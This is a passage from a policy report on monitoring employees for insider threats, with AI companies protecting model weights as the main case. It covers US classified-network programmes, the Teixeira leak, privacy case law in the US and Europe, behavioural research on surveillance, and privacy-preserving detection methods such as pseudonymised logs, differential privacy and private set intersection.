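Critics object that consent is not free when a job depends on it. The contractor rule partly supports this objection, since a company must report an employee who refuses to sign the government's non-disclosure agreement. It must also report one who no longer wants a clearance, and give the reason. Officials reply that nobody is entitled to a clearance, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). That is a reasonable answer to the employee, who can look for other work, but it does not help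 a relative who has signed nothing and writes to the employee's unclassified work address.

The premise about closed systems is stronger. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, and staff normally leave their phones outside rooms with classified terminals. They have little opportunity to write to a doctor or send private end-to-end encrypted messages from these terminals, so recording everything on them captures mostly work.

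That argument is weaker for unclassified networks. The minimum standards do not specifically require user activity monitoring there, though NITTF's 2017 guide reports that some programmes have found it useful. DoD tells its component organisations to decide how to monitor unclassified systems based on their own priorities and risks. The 2024 instruction replaced an August 2023 DoD memorandum on the "stand-down" of such monitoring on the department's main unclassified network. The argument is weaker still for the personnel records, because an analyst could misread a legitimate grievance, such as an employee's discrimination complaint, as a warning sign. NITTF replies that personnel records can also clear people, and that agencies must follow the laws on sharing them.

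Under need-to-know access, people with a clearance may read a file only if their work requires it. The 2011 order has conflicting aims here, because it also calls for agencies to share classified information "immediately with authorized users around the world". Manning and Snowden could both reach far more than their jobs required. When computer systems allow such broad access, monitoring software needs accurate information about each person's job to detect when they read files their work does not require.

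The standards require agencies to consult their lawyers and their civil liberties and privacy officials. Cleared officials also review the programme, but the agency head chooses them. DoD has a separate official for privacy and civil liberties, and its inspector general may evaluate the programme. Even so, the order gives employees no right they can enforce in court. An employee who suspects misuse must rely on other laws, such as the Privacy Act, and is unlikely to know which rule triggered the alert.

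Officials also try to reassure staff that the programmes look for unusual behaviour and "do not target individuals", in the words of the 2017 guide. But the directive requires agencies to attribute every recording to an individual. The programmes avoid targeting individuals only in the sense that the software records everybody, so nobody has to choose a target beforehand.

Contractors must also report adverse information about cleared employees to the government. The rule forbids reports based on rumour and cites court decisions that protect companies from defamation claims over required reports. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless warned that the rule puts contractors in a very difficult position and is likely to lead to litigation.

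### Whistleblowing by cleared staff

Section 7(e) of the 2011 order bars insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. NITTF distinguishes these disclosures from leaks by who receives the information. An employee may take a concern to someone legally allowed to hear it, such as an inspector general, but not to a newspaper. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also lets staff report to the congressional intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general. Contractors must tell their employees that government hotlines are open to them.

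Despite its name, the 1998 act did not itself protect anyone against retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 added protections for intelligence employees, and Congress extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. Snowden, who was a contractor in 2013, fell outside most of them. The lawful channels were less safe for a contractor than officials imply when they argue that he should have used them.

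Monitoring can expose whistleblowers, since a keystroke recorder captures a complaint to an inspector general along with everything else. Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate in April 2014 that the head of the FBI's programme had tried to reassure Grassley's staff by saying that whistleblowers had to register to be protected, so the programme would know to avoid them. Grassley was alarmed, because many whistleblowers would not want to identify themselves to the people monitoring them. That July, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, wrote that if monitoring staff came across a protected disclosure, there was no intention to report it to agency leaders. An employee who wants to complain about those leaders therefore has to trust the monitoring staff not to tell them.

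### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard's 102nd Intelligence Wing. From 2022 until April 2023, he posted classified information in Discord chat groups, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed documents. The FBI arrested him that April, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, describes how colleagues had repeatedly noticed Teixeira's interest in classified intelligence. Supervisors told Teixeira in the autumn of 2022 to stop taking notes on it, and later to stop "deep dives" into it. Nobody checked what one of the notes said or whether Teixeira had shredded it. Early in 2023 a colleague again saw Teixeira reading intelligence unrelated to the job.

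Between them, people in the unit and its leadership knew of up to four such incidents. A few who knew most of the story deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. According to the Inspector General, if any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. The investigation found no evidence that supervisors knew about the leaks. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel.

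Teixeira had a clearance and worked on a closed government network, so two of the conditions for close monitoring were in place, but need-to-know access had broken down. Technicians needed access to the top secret network to maintain it, but did not need to read the intelligence on it. The unit blurred this distinction by inviting them to classified briefings so that they would understand the mission. Staff on night shifts were sometimes alone for hours and could print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing.

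The government also had logs of the documents Teixeira had opened and of his search for the word "leak" on the day of the first press reports. An FBI agent cited both in an affidavit written within days of the leak becoming public. User activity monitoring with a well-chosen trigger might have caught the reading or the printing without relying on colleagues, but analysts would have needed to know what a network technician had no reason to read, whereas colleagues had already seen the behaviour. The fear of an overreaction also points to a risk of strict programmes. If staff expect one report to ruin a colleague's career, they may keep quiet, and the programme loses one of its best sources of information.

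### How fully the programmes are in place

Agencies must assess their own programmes every year, and NITTF carries out independent assessments, but the 2011 order does not require anyone to publish the results. By 2017 NITTF had assessed more than 85 departments and agencies. It introduced a more advanced framework soon afterwards, and its FAQ included a question about why it was doing so while many agencies were still working to meet the 2012 minimum standards.

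The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about defence programmes in 2015. All six organisations it examined had begun to apply the minimum standards, but only three had established the baseline of normal activity that behaviour analytics depends on. That audit is old, and the defence department has since rewritten its instruction.

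Some monitoring gaps are technical. NITTF's 2024 guide says that agencies have had difficulty installing user activity monitoring on parts of their networks, especially those used for special access programmes, which hold some of the most tightly restricted secrets. Agencies have added local audit tools there instead. Some of the most valuable information may therefore get less of the monitoring that the directive treats as essential.

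The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency still checks contractors' programmes against the minimum requirements, according to its page *Insider Threat*. It is also developing a way to rate each programme's maturity under five headings, including user activity monitoring. A contractor can currently pass by having the basic elements in place, without showing that they would catch a thief.

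## Corporate monitoring and the limits set by privacy law

No directive requires an AI company that does no classified work to record its staff's keystrokes. Whether it may do so depends largely on where its staff work. In most of the United States, an employer may record almost anything on a laptop it owns, though a few states require it to tell employees first. In Europe, an employer must justify each measure and explain why a less intrusive one would not be enough.

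*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources on the law and practice of staff monitoring, with a focus on the United States. Gelman and colleagues argue that monitoring is legitimate because it is aimed at insiders who might do harm, but that employers often collect far more than this purpose requires. They also think that collecting less would help analysts, who can miss an important alert among thousands of trivial ones. This is plausible, but the review contains no new measurements, and they leave testing the idea to future research.

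### Federal law in the United States

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, the Wiretap Act, forbids intercepting communications in transit. Another, the Stored Communications Act, forbids unauthorised access to messages a service provider holds. Both have exceptions that cover most ordinary monitoring by employers.

The broadest exception is consent. Under federal law only one party to a communication has to agree, so an employee who signs a monitoring policy also allows the employer to monitor messages from friends who never agreed to it. Some states require every party to agree, including California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters. California courts have mostly applied this rule to phone calls and, more recently, to website tracking, so it is uncertain how they would treat an employer's screenshots of a chat.

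Employers may also use telephone and similar equipment to listen in "the ordinary course of business". In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a sales company listened to an employee's personal call about a job interview elsewhere. A federal appeals court ruled that the company could listen only for as long as it took to recognise the call as personal. A supervisor can stop listening at that point, but software that takes a screenshot every few minutes will keep capturing personal activity unless someone has configured it to skip private apps.

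A company that runs its own email or chat service has wider powers. It may intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its property, and the Stored Communications Act does not stop it from reading what its own servers store. These powers do not extend to an employee's personal account with another provider. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, which Gelman and colleagues discuss, an employer opened a former employee's personal email accounts without authorisation. A federal court in New York found that this violated the Act, and it barred the employer from using the emails in its lawsuit.

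Monitoring on the laptop itself may fall outside the Wiretap Act. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California ruled that a device recording keystrokes between the keyboard and the computer had not intercepted an electronic communication, because the keystrokes were not yet travelling over a network. Other judges have disagreed, though in *Rene v. G.F. Fishers* (2011) a judge in Indiana accepted similar reasoning about keystroke software on a shop's computer. The judge still let the employee sue under the Stored Communications Act, because managers had allegedly used a captured password to open her personal email. Under the reasoning in *Ropp*, federal wiretap law protects employees less on the device, where an employer can read end-to-end encrypted messages, than on the network.

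### State laws on notice and personal accounts

Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Maine sets new restrictions on workplace monitoring and surveillance* (2026), calls these notice-only statutes, which leave employers free to monitor whatever they have disclosed. In California, the Consumer Privacy Act's partial exemption for staff data expired at the start of 2023, and the larger companies the Act covers have to tell employees what categories of data they collect and why. Gelman and colleagues appear to be mistaken when they write that the Act requires no notice to employees.

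Several states also forbid employers to demand access to personal online accounts. In Illinois and New York, an employer may not require an employee or applicant to hand over the password to a personal account, and Illinois also forbids punishing someone for refusing. Both states still allow employers to monitor their own equipment. An employee who opens a personal account on a work laptop may therefore expose messages that the employer could not have demanded.

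Maine went further with a law on employer surveillance that took effect on 29 July 2026. According to the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026), an employer must tell staff before it begins monitoring them, repeat the notice in writing every year, and tell applicants at interview. The law covers monitoring by practically any electronic device or system, with exceptions for security cameras and for tracking company vehicles. It has no exception for software that protects trade secrets, so a company with researchers in Maine has to disclose its endpoint agent.

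The law also bars employers from using audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or personal car unless the job requires it, which would normally rule out switching on a remote worker's webcam. According to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026), employees may also refuse to install monitoring apps on a personal device, and the employer may not retaliate. For an AI company, this right to refuse matters more than the duty to give notice, because a refusal leaves the phone unmanaged. The company can then keep the phone off its network or supply a company phone.

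Fines under the law range from $100 to $500 per violation, which would be negligible for a large AI company. But telling staff that they are monitored costs little, and RAND already recommends it as a deterrent.

### The Bărbulescu factors

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights issued the leading European judgment, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, in September 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded everything he wrote there for about a week. When he said he had used the account only for work, managers produced a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and his fiancée, and later dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The Grand Chamber decided by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect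 his private life and correspondence.

National courts, the European Court of Human Rights explained, should consider six factors in such cases:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance
2. how far the monitoring extended, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content
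4. whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the same aim
5. what consequences the employee suffered, and whether the employer used the results only for its stated purpose
6. whether there were adequate safeguards, above all to stop the employer from reading content without prior warning

The employee must also be able to ask a court to check that the employer met these conditions.

Bărbulescu had signed rules that banned all personal use of company equipment, and had seen a notice that a colleague had been dismissed for breaking them. The Court did not accept either as notice of monitoring, because nobody had told him that his employer might read his messages. In Europe, therefore, banning personal use of work devices, as RAND recommends, would not entitle an employer to read the private messages that staff still write on them.

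Under the ruling, a company cannot read staff messages merely because it owns valuable secrets. One of the Romanian courts had mentioned, among other dangers, that employees might disclose trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these dangers "theoretical", since nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. The judgment probably does not require every employer to show that the particular employee was already a danger, which would make preventive monitoring impossible. The Court was discussing a decision to read one man's entire correspondence, and it said that monitoring the flow of messages needs less justification.

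### Covert monitoring

Advance notice of monitoring can defeat an investigation, because a suspect who is warned will stop or change methods. The Court considered this problem in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). The manager of a Spanish supermarket had found gaps between stock and sales that grew over five months to more than €20,000 a month. He installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the checkouts, and told staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days the hidden cameras had recorded several employees stealing or helping others steal, and the company dismissed 14 people.

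The Grand Chamber found, by 14 votes to three, that the filming had not violated the workers' privacy. It said that a slight suspicion would not justify secret filming, but that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, together with substantial losses, could. It gave weight to signs that several employees were acting together. It also took into account that the filming was short, that few people watched the recordings, and that the checkouts were open to the public. Employees have much stronger grounds to expect privacy in a message to a spouse than at a public checkout, so the judgment gives less support to secretly recording their screens.

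In August 2023, the French department store La Samaritaine hid cameras in its stockrooms after thefts there increased. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it €100,000 in September 2025, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Hidden cameras*. The store had not properly involved its data protection officer. Secret cameras can be lawful in exceptional circumstances, according to the CNIL's *Hidden cameras*, but the employer must use them only temporarily and must first document why they comply with data protection law. An AI company whose logs showed a researcher copying a set of weights to an unknown server would have a much better case for brief, secret monitoring than one that only suspected a leak somewhere, but it would still have to document its reasons before it started.

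### The GDPR and two French cases

The human rights convention binds states and affects employers through national courts, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly. Employers can seldom rely on consent under the GDPR, because staff are rarely free to refuse. Most instead claim a "legitimate interest" in monitoring. They must show that the monitoring is necessary for that interest and that employees' rights do not outweigh it. They must also collect no more data than the purpose requires and delete it once it is no longer needed for that purpose. If the monitoring carries a high risk to employees, they must assess its effects in writing beforehand. Fines for breaking the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

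The CNIL applied these rules to screen capture in December 2024, when it fined a French property company €40,000. Botchorichvili's *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor, which the company had installed on the computers of staff who worked from home. *Employee monitoring at work* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that from September 2021 to October 2022 the software counted periods without mouse movement or typing, which the company could deduct from a person's pay. The software also recorded which websites and programs each person used, and took screenshots at intervals that managers chose for each employee. Cameras in the office continuously recorded staff with sound, supposedly to prevent theft.

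According to the CNIL, the software intruded so far on employees' rights that the company had no lawful basis for using it. The company had also told staff too little and had not assessed the risks beforehand. Several people shared one administrator login to the recordings, so nobody could trace who had looked at them. An AI company could avoid the last three faults with better administration. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is also a weightier aim than checking whether somebody is typing. But the proportionality problem would remain if the AI company took regular screenshots of everyone.

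The courts have since been more tolerant of narrow monitoring. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for how it tracked workers through their handheld scanners. France's highest administrative court reduced the fine to €15 million two years later, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports. The court accepted three indicators that the CNIL had rejected. One recorded an event only when a worker scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart, which might mean an error, and another only when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes. But the court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon should not have kept every indicator for 31 days, because the company could not explain why its purposes required it.

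The Amazon ruling supports security tools that record only specified events, such as transfers above a certain size. The part about retention is more of a problem, because a thief may copy weights in small portions over months, and investigators would need old records to notice. But the court did not set a general 31-day limit, so a company could probably keep transfer logs longer if it showed why detecting slow theft requires them and deleted its other telemetry sooner.

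Retained records can also hurt employees in ways the employer never intended. The clothing chain H&M kept notes on the health, absences and family problems of staff in Nuremberg. A mistake exposed the files to others in the company, and a German regulator fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020. Gelman and colleagues use the case to distinguish several harms that one set of records can cause when managers collect the details, combine them, use them to make decisions or let them leak. Monitoring can also become more intrusive over time. The bank Barclays first gave managers anonymous figures on how long staff spent at their desks, then expanded the tool to track individuals.

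### Germany and the United Kingdom

In Germany, an employer may need the agreement of a works council, which employees elect, to monitor staff devices. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this right to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose, so it covers endpoint agents and most logging tools. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A company without a works council does not need this agreement, but employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff.

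The council usually negotiates a written agreement on what the software records, who may see the data, and often whether the employer may use it to discipline people. Negotiation gives employees more influence than a notice does, and it requires an AI company to explain its security monitoring to the employees' representatives. The company may resist disclosing detailed alert rules, because a thief could use them, but it can describe the categories of data without revealing the alert thresholds.

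The law limits what monitoring a works council can agree to. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a web developer for doing private work in office hours. The employer had installed software that logged every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. The court held that such software was unlawful without a suspicion, based on specific facts, of a crime or another serious breach of duty. It refused to consider the recordings, and the dismissal failed. The judges compared the intrusion to covert video surveillance, even though the employer had told staff that it would record all use of its systems.

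The United Kingdom kept the substance of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance covers screen captures as well as video and audio recording. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) summarises the regulator's position as being that such monitoring must be "necessary, proportionate, and transparent". The regulator advises employers to consult workers and assess the risks before they begin. Covert monitoring should be exceptional, for example where an employer suspects a crime or gross misconduct, and senior management should authorise it. The regulator also reminds employers that people expect more privacy at home than in an office. British employers do not have to obtain a works council's consent.

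### Two measures under the same test

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, and 50 of them, the maximum RAND suggests, work directly with the model weights. To prevent theft of the weights, the company is considering two measures. One captures every employee's screen every five minutes. The other logs transfers by the 50 people out of the systems that hold the weights, recording the account, time, file, size and destination, but no messages. The table applies the six factors.

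| Factor | Screenshots of all staff | Transfer logs for staff with weight access |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company can warn staff, but not the people who write to them | The company can tell all 50 exactly what it records |
| Extent | Content of everything on screen, for 2,000 people, all day | Facts about file transfers, for 50 people |
| Reasons | Most of the people recorded have no access to the weights | Everyone recorded could copy the weights |
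| Less intrusive method | Transfer logs and limits on outgoing data | Blocking more transfers would help, but investigators still need to know who made the others |
| Consequences | Managers could discover an illness or a job search and act on it | An unexplained transfer leads to questions about that transfer |
| Safeguards | Staff must protect a huge archive of readable images | A few investigators can use a small log, with codes in place of names until they need to identify someone |

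The screenshots would total 192,000 over an eight-hour day, nearly all irrelevant to the weights. The company would find this very hard to defend in Europe, mainly because of the second and fourth factors. It would be reading content on a vast scale when a log of file transfers serves the same purpose better. The transfer logs would probably be lawful if the company gave proper notice and used them only for security. They would be harder to defend if they covered every file on employees' laptops, because the names of personal files can reveal quite a lot.

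The company can fairly reply that a transfer log will not detect an employee copying a few lines about a training method into a private chat, while a screenshot might. For the theft of algorithmic insight, the log is therefore not an equally effective alternative, and the argument under the fourth factor is much weaker. But this would justify monitoring only the people who know the method, within the projects that use it, and many of the 2,000 would have nothing to do with either. A screenshot every five minutes could also easily miss the message. The company would have a stronger case for recording only sessions in which someone opens the most sensitive material, or one person's screen for a short time after a documented suspicion.

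In most US states, by contrast, the company could lawfully use both measures on its own laptops with consent. An international company therefore has to decide whether to apply the European limits to its American staff as well or run two systems.

### How monitoring affects behaviour

Most research on how staff respond to monitoring concerns performance monitoring, in which the employer measures how much or how well people work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 independent samples, totalling 23,461 people, and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers reported more stress, whatever form the monitoring took, but they had better attitudes towards it when it was open and less invasive.

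Siegel, König and Lazar's 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples also looked at misconduct. Monitoring was associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or breaking rules. The correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. It may arise because employers introduce monitoring where staff already misbehave.

In *Stripped of Agency* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues tested whether monitoring leads employees to break rules. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, including unapproved breaks and theft of office equipment. They then gave about 200 other employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense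 of personal responsibility, since people who feel controlled leave it to the controller to prevent wrongdoing. The effect was smaller among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

The experiment shows that surveillance can cause dishonesty, at least when the stakes are low. Stealing model weights is much more serious than cheating on a task and could bring a prison sentence, so fear of being caught may matter more for theft.

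By contrast, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) found that theft fell and sales rose after 392 restaurants introduced software to detect theft by waiters, such as cancelling a bill after the customer had paid cash. The restaurants adopted the software at different dates, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. The improvement came mostly from existing staff changing their behaviour, not from thieves leaving. The software analysed sales records for patterns of theft, which makes it closer to transfer logging than to screen recording.

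Whether a person or an algorithm does the monitoring also seems to matter. In *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments with nearly 1,200 people in total. In three of the four, participants felt less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did, and in two they were more inclined to resist the algorithm. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and they objected less if the employer presented the algorithm as a way to help them improve. A company that uses behaviour analytics to look for thieves can't honestly say that, but it can explain what the software looks for and have a person review every alert.

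These studies give an AI company more reason to monitor access to its weights openly than to record everybody's work, but none of them measured espionage or the theft of trade secrets, which are too rare for an experiment. Gelman and colleagues list resentment towards the employer among the characteristics of deliberate insiders, so monitoring that staff consider unfair could slightly increase the risk it is meant to reduce. They also expect deliberate insiders who know about the monitoring to switch to channels the employer does not watch.

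## Methods that detect theft while revealing less

A log of file transfers reveals less than a screen recording, but someone at the company can still read all of it. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have looked for ways to search such records for wrongdoing without showing anyone the whole thing. Each method below hides some information from some people, but someone else can undo that protection. At most companies that is the employer, which controls the laptops, the network and the logs.

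| Method | What it hides, and from whom | What it can still detect | Who can undo the protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised logs | Names, from analysts | Unusual activity on one account | Whoever keeps the list of names; in threshold schemes, anyone with enough alerts | On sale; threshold schemes are prototypes |
| Differentially private statistics | Each person's contribution, from everyone who sees the results | Trends across many people | Whoever holds the raw records | Used for official statistics, rarely in security |
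| Private matching against a protected list | Other files, from the company; the list, from the laptop | Copies of known files | Whoever controls the list or the software | Used to check passwords; plain matching is common in security products |
| Inspection of encrypted traffic | Innocent traffic, from the gateway | Listed words or forbidden destinations | In some versions, the gateway itself after a match | Prototypes |
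| Computation on encrypted logs | Log entries, from the server that analyses them | Totals and search terms chosen in advance | Whoever holds the key | Mostly prototypes |
| Automated reviewer | Content, from human staff | Whatever the software can recognise | Whoever sets its instructions or keeps the originals | On sale, usually without strict limits on what it reports |

### Pseudonymised logs

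Pseudonymisation replaces each name in a log with a code. An analyst can see that user 4471 downloaded far more than usual, but learns the user's identity only if there is reason to ask for it. Detection works almost as well as it does with names, because behaviour analytics can group events by account without identifying the owner.

The code must be hard to reverse. One shortcut is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that can't be directly reversed. Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues (2019) warn in *PEEPLL* that this fails when there are few possible inputs. Anyone with a list of 2,000 employees can hash every name in well under a second and see which result matches the code.

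Zimmer and colleagues' own prototype for security monitoring assigns each person a random code and keeps the codes in a separate "vault". The software that collects log entries scrambles each name with a secret key before requesting a code from the vault, which therefore never receives the name itself. An intruder in the vault would find only codes and scrambled names. If the collecting software were compromised, it could still record every name it handled, and they say only organisational rules can prevent this. They left the procedure for recovering a name to future work.

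With an ordinary list matching codes to names, employees have to trust whoever keeps it. In 2000, Biskup and Flegel's *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection* proposed a scheme that lets analysts identify a person only once the log contains enough suspicious events by that person. The scheme adapts secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir developed in 1979. Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing.

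Here is a simplified version with a threshold of three alerts. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The logging software encrypts the employee's name with a random key, in this case 42.
2. It chooses a random curve that equals the key at x = 0, such as f(x) = 42 + 7x + 5x². Any three points determine a curve of this form.
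3. Each time the employee sets off an alert, the software writes a new point on the curve into the log in place of the name. The first three points are (1, 54), (2, 76) and (3, 7).
4. After two alerts, the analyst has learned nothing about the key. For each of the 101 possible keys, exactly one such curve passes through both points.
5. After the third alert, the analyst can calculate f(0) = 3 × 54 − 3 × 76 + 7 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101, and use this key to decrypt the name.

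The analyst also has to know which points belong together. If the software labels each person's points with a common code, it links that person's alerts from the start. Without labels, the analyst has to try combinations, and 1,000 alerts contain about 166 million sets of three. *Revocable Privacy*, a set of seminar slides by Coroş, van der Laan and colleagues, discusses the same difficulty in a scheme for catching thieves who cut open the canvas covers of lorries at successive motorway car parks. Cameras encrypt each number plate, and the plate becomes readable only after enough cameras have seen it. A faster version prepares a share for every possible plate, which is practical when there are few possibilities, as with a company's staff list.

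Counting alerts works better against a thief who visits many car parks than against one who copies a set of weights in a single transfer. The software could write three points at once for any transfer above a certain size, but then the threshold would no longer protect someone whose large transfer was innocent. Cryptography also cannot establish that an alert was justified. Coroş and colleagues list "fuzzy" rules, such as those based on machine learning, separately from rules that count events. If behaviour analytics generates the alerts, a researcher who changes projects may set off three in a week and lose the protection. The company could also lower the threshold or keep a second log, because it controls the logging software, which handles every name before replacing it.

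Commercial products rely on access rules instead. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management shows analysts a code such as AnonIS8-988 in place of a name. Administrators write the detection policies and investigators open the alerts, and neither group can do the other's task, although an administrator may let investigators adjust the policies' thresholds. Every risk indicator is off until an administrator selects it, and the product logs what administrators do.

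These codes are easy to undo. Names remain visible inside files and in the metadata of files and activities, and they reappear when the company exports alerts to certain other systems. They also appear on the dashboard of the product's Triage Agent, which ranks alerts by priority. An administrator can switch the codes off, which also reveals the names of people with past alerts. itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management* reposts a notice that, from May 2026, analysts would be able to read the prompts that employees with coded names had typed into AI tools, and the replies. At an AI company, such a prompt could easily reveal both an unreleased method and the person working on it.

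### Small groups

Pseudonyms protect people poorly when few others do the same work. Suppose an analyst at an AI company reads logs for a research group of 40, with names replaced by numbers, and wonders who user 17 is. User 17 opens a code repository that only five people use, and usually starts work before eight, as only two of those five do. One of those two was on holiday last week, when user 17's account was idle. The analyst can now identify user 17 from three facts that any colleague might know.

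In the best case for the analyst, each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates. Six such facts are enough to single out one person among 40, since 2⁶ is 64, and only five more are needed for a company of 2,000. The size of the group may therefore matter less than what analysts already know about the staff and how distinctive the logged details are.

Once the analyst has identified user 17, they can link every other entry under that code to the same person, including entries from months ago. Zimmer and colleagues note that such profiles become more revealing over time, and cite many cases in which people re-identified supposedly anonymous data. If the company changed the codes every week, a researcher who copied weights in small portions over several months would look like a series of different people, and the analyst could soon use the repository to identify the person behind each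 new code.

Removing details that the detection rule does not need and employing analysts who do not know the group would protect privacy more than pseudonyms would. A rule about large transfers needs the size, time and destination, but probably not the name of the project. In a group of 40, pseudonyms still help against idle curiosity and may keep an analyst from prejudging someone they dislike, but they will not stop an analyst who wants to identify someone. The GDPR treats pseudonymised records as personal data when someone can link them back to a person.

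### The limit of differential privacy

A differentially private system adds random noise to its results so that no one person's records can change them much. This guarantee holds whatever the analyst already knows, so it would protect even the group of 40.

Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ only in one employee's records, and let M be the method that analyses them. M satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

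Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely one person's records can make any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. Smaller values of either give more privacy.

Now suppose that the result is a flag on that employee. In D the employee's records show a theft, and in D′ they show ordinary work. The definition then says directly that

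detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

A differentially private detector with ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can flag at most about 2.7 per cent of thieves (2.718 × 1 per cent). Since theft is rare, a company with 2,000 employees would probably want far fewer false alarms, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent the limit on detection falls to 0.27 per cent. Better software cannot raise these limits, because a useful alarm about a person has to depend heavily on that person's records, and differential privacy allows the result to depend on them very little.

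A company could choose a larger ε, but to catch 90 per cent of thieves with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would need an ε of at least ln 90, or about 4.5. A person's records could then make a flag up to 90 times as likely, which is a weak privacy guarantee. With ε = 1, the company could raise δ instead, but δ would have to be about 0.87, which is high enough to make the guarantee almost meaningless.

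*Exploring the Integration of Differential Privacy in Cybersecurity Analytics* (Sedraoui, Benmachiche and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, stating that noise lets security systems detect threats without disclosing private information. Noise can do this for a threat that shows up in many people's records, such as malicious software spreading through an office, but under the bound it cannot do so reliably for a single thief. The paper also acknowledges that safe analysis of security data is not yet widely adopted, and that the restrictions on queries make complicated analysis difficult.

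The statistics are still useful for managing a monitoring programme. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 employees sent more than 10 GB out of the company last week. The usual method for counts, with ε = 1, adds noise that keeps the reported count within about 3 of the true one 95 per cent of the time, so the company might see 38 or 42. That is accurate enough to estimate how many alerts a 10 GB rule would produce before the company switches it on. The company could also check whether one office gets more alerts than another, or give a works council accurate figures on the scale of monitoring. However, the noise would usually hide the difference between one thief and none.

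Each new release weakens the privacy guarantee. In the worst case, 52 weekly counts, each with ε = 1, add up to a total ε of 52 over the year. To keep the total down, a company has to publish fewer figures or add more noise to each.

### Matching against a protected list

Data loss prevention software that looks for the fingerprints of protected files can report matches and nothing else, but one machine has to hold both the laptop's fingerprints and the company's to compare them. If the laptop stores the company's list, an employee may be able to test whether a particular file is on the list. If the company's server receives the laptop's fingerprints, the company can test them against any document, such as a union leaflet.

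Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, a function H turns each fingerprint into a number, which is then raised to a secret exponent modulo a very large prime. The modulus makes it practically impossible to work out the exponent from the result.

1. The company picks a secret number b and sends the laptop H(y)^b for each protected file y.
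2. The laptop picks its own secret number a, raises each of these values to the power a, and returns H(y)^(ab) in the same order.
3. The laptop also sends H(x)^a for each of its own files x.
4. The company raises these to the power b, which gives H(x)^(ab).
5. Two equal values mean that the laptop holds a copy of a protected file. The order of the returned values shows which file it is.

If both sides follow the protocol, the company learns which protected files are on the laptop and how many files the laptop checked, while the laptop can determine only the length of the company's list. Google has used a related method to warn people when their passwords have leaked, but major data loss prevention products do not appear to offer it for finding stolen files.

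This kind of matching finds only exact copies. Changing a single number in a file of weights changes its fingerprint, so the method is more likely to find a forgotten copy than to stop a careful thief. It would also miss a reworded description of a training method.

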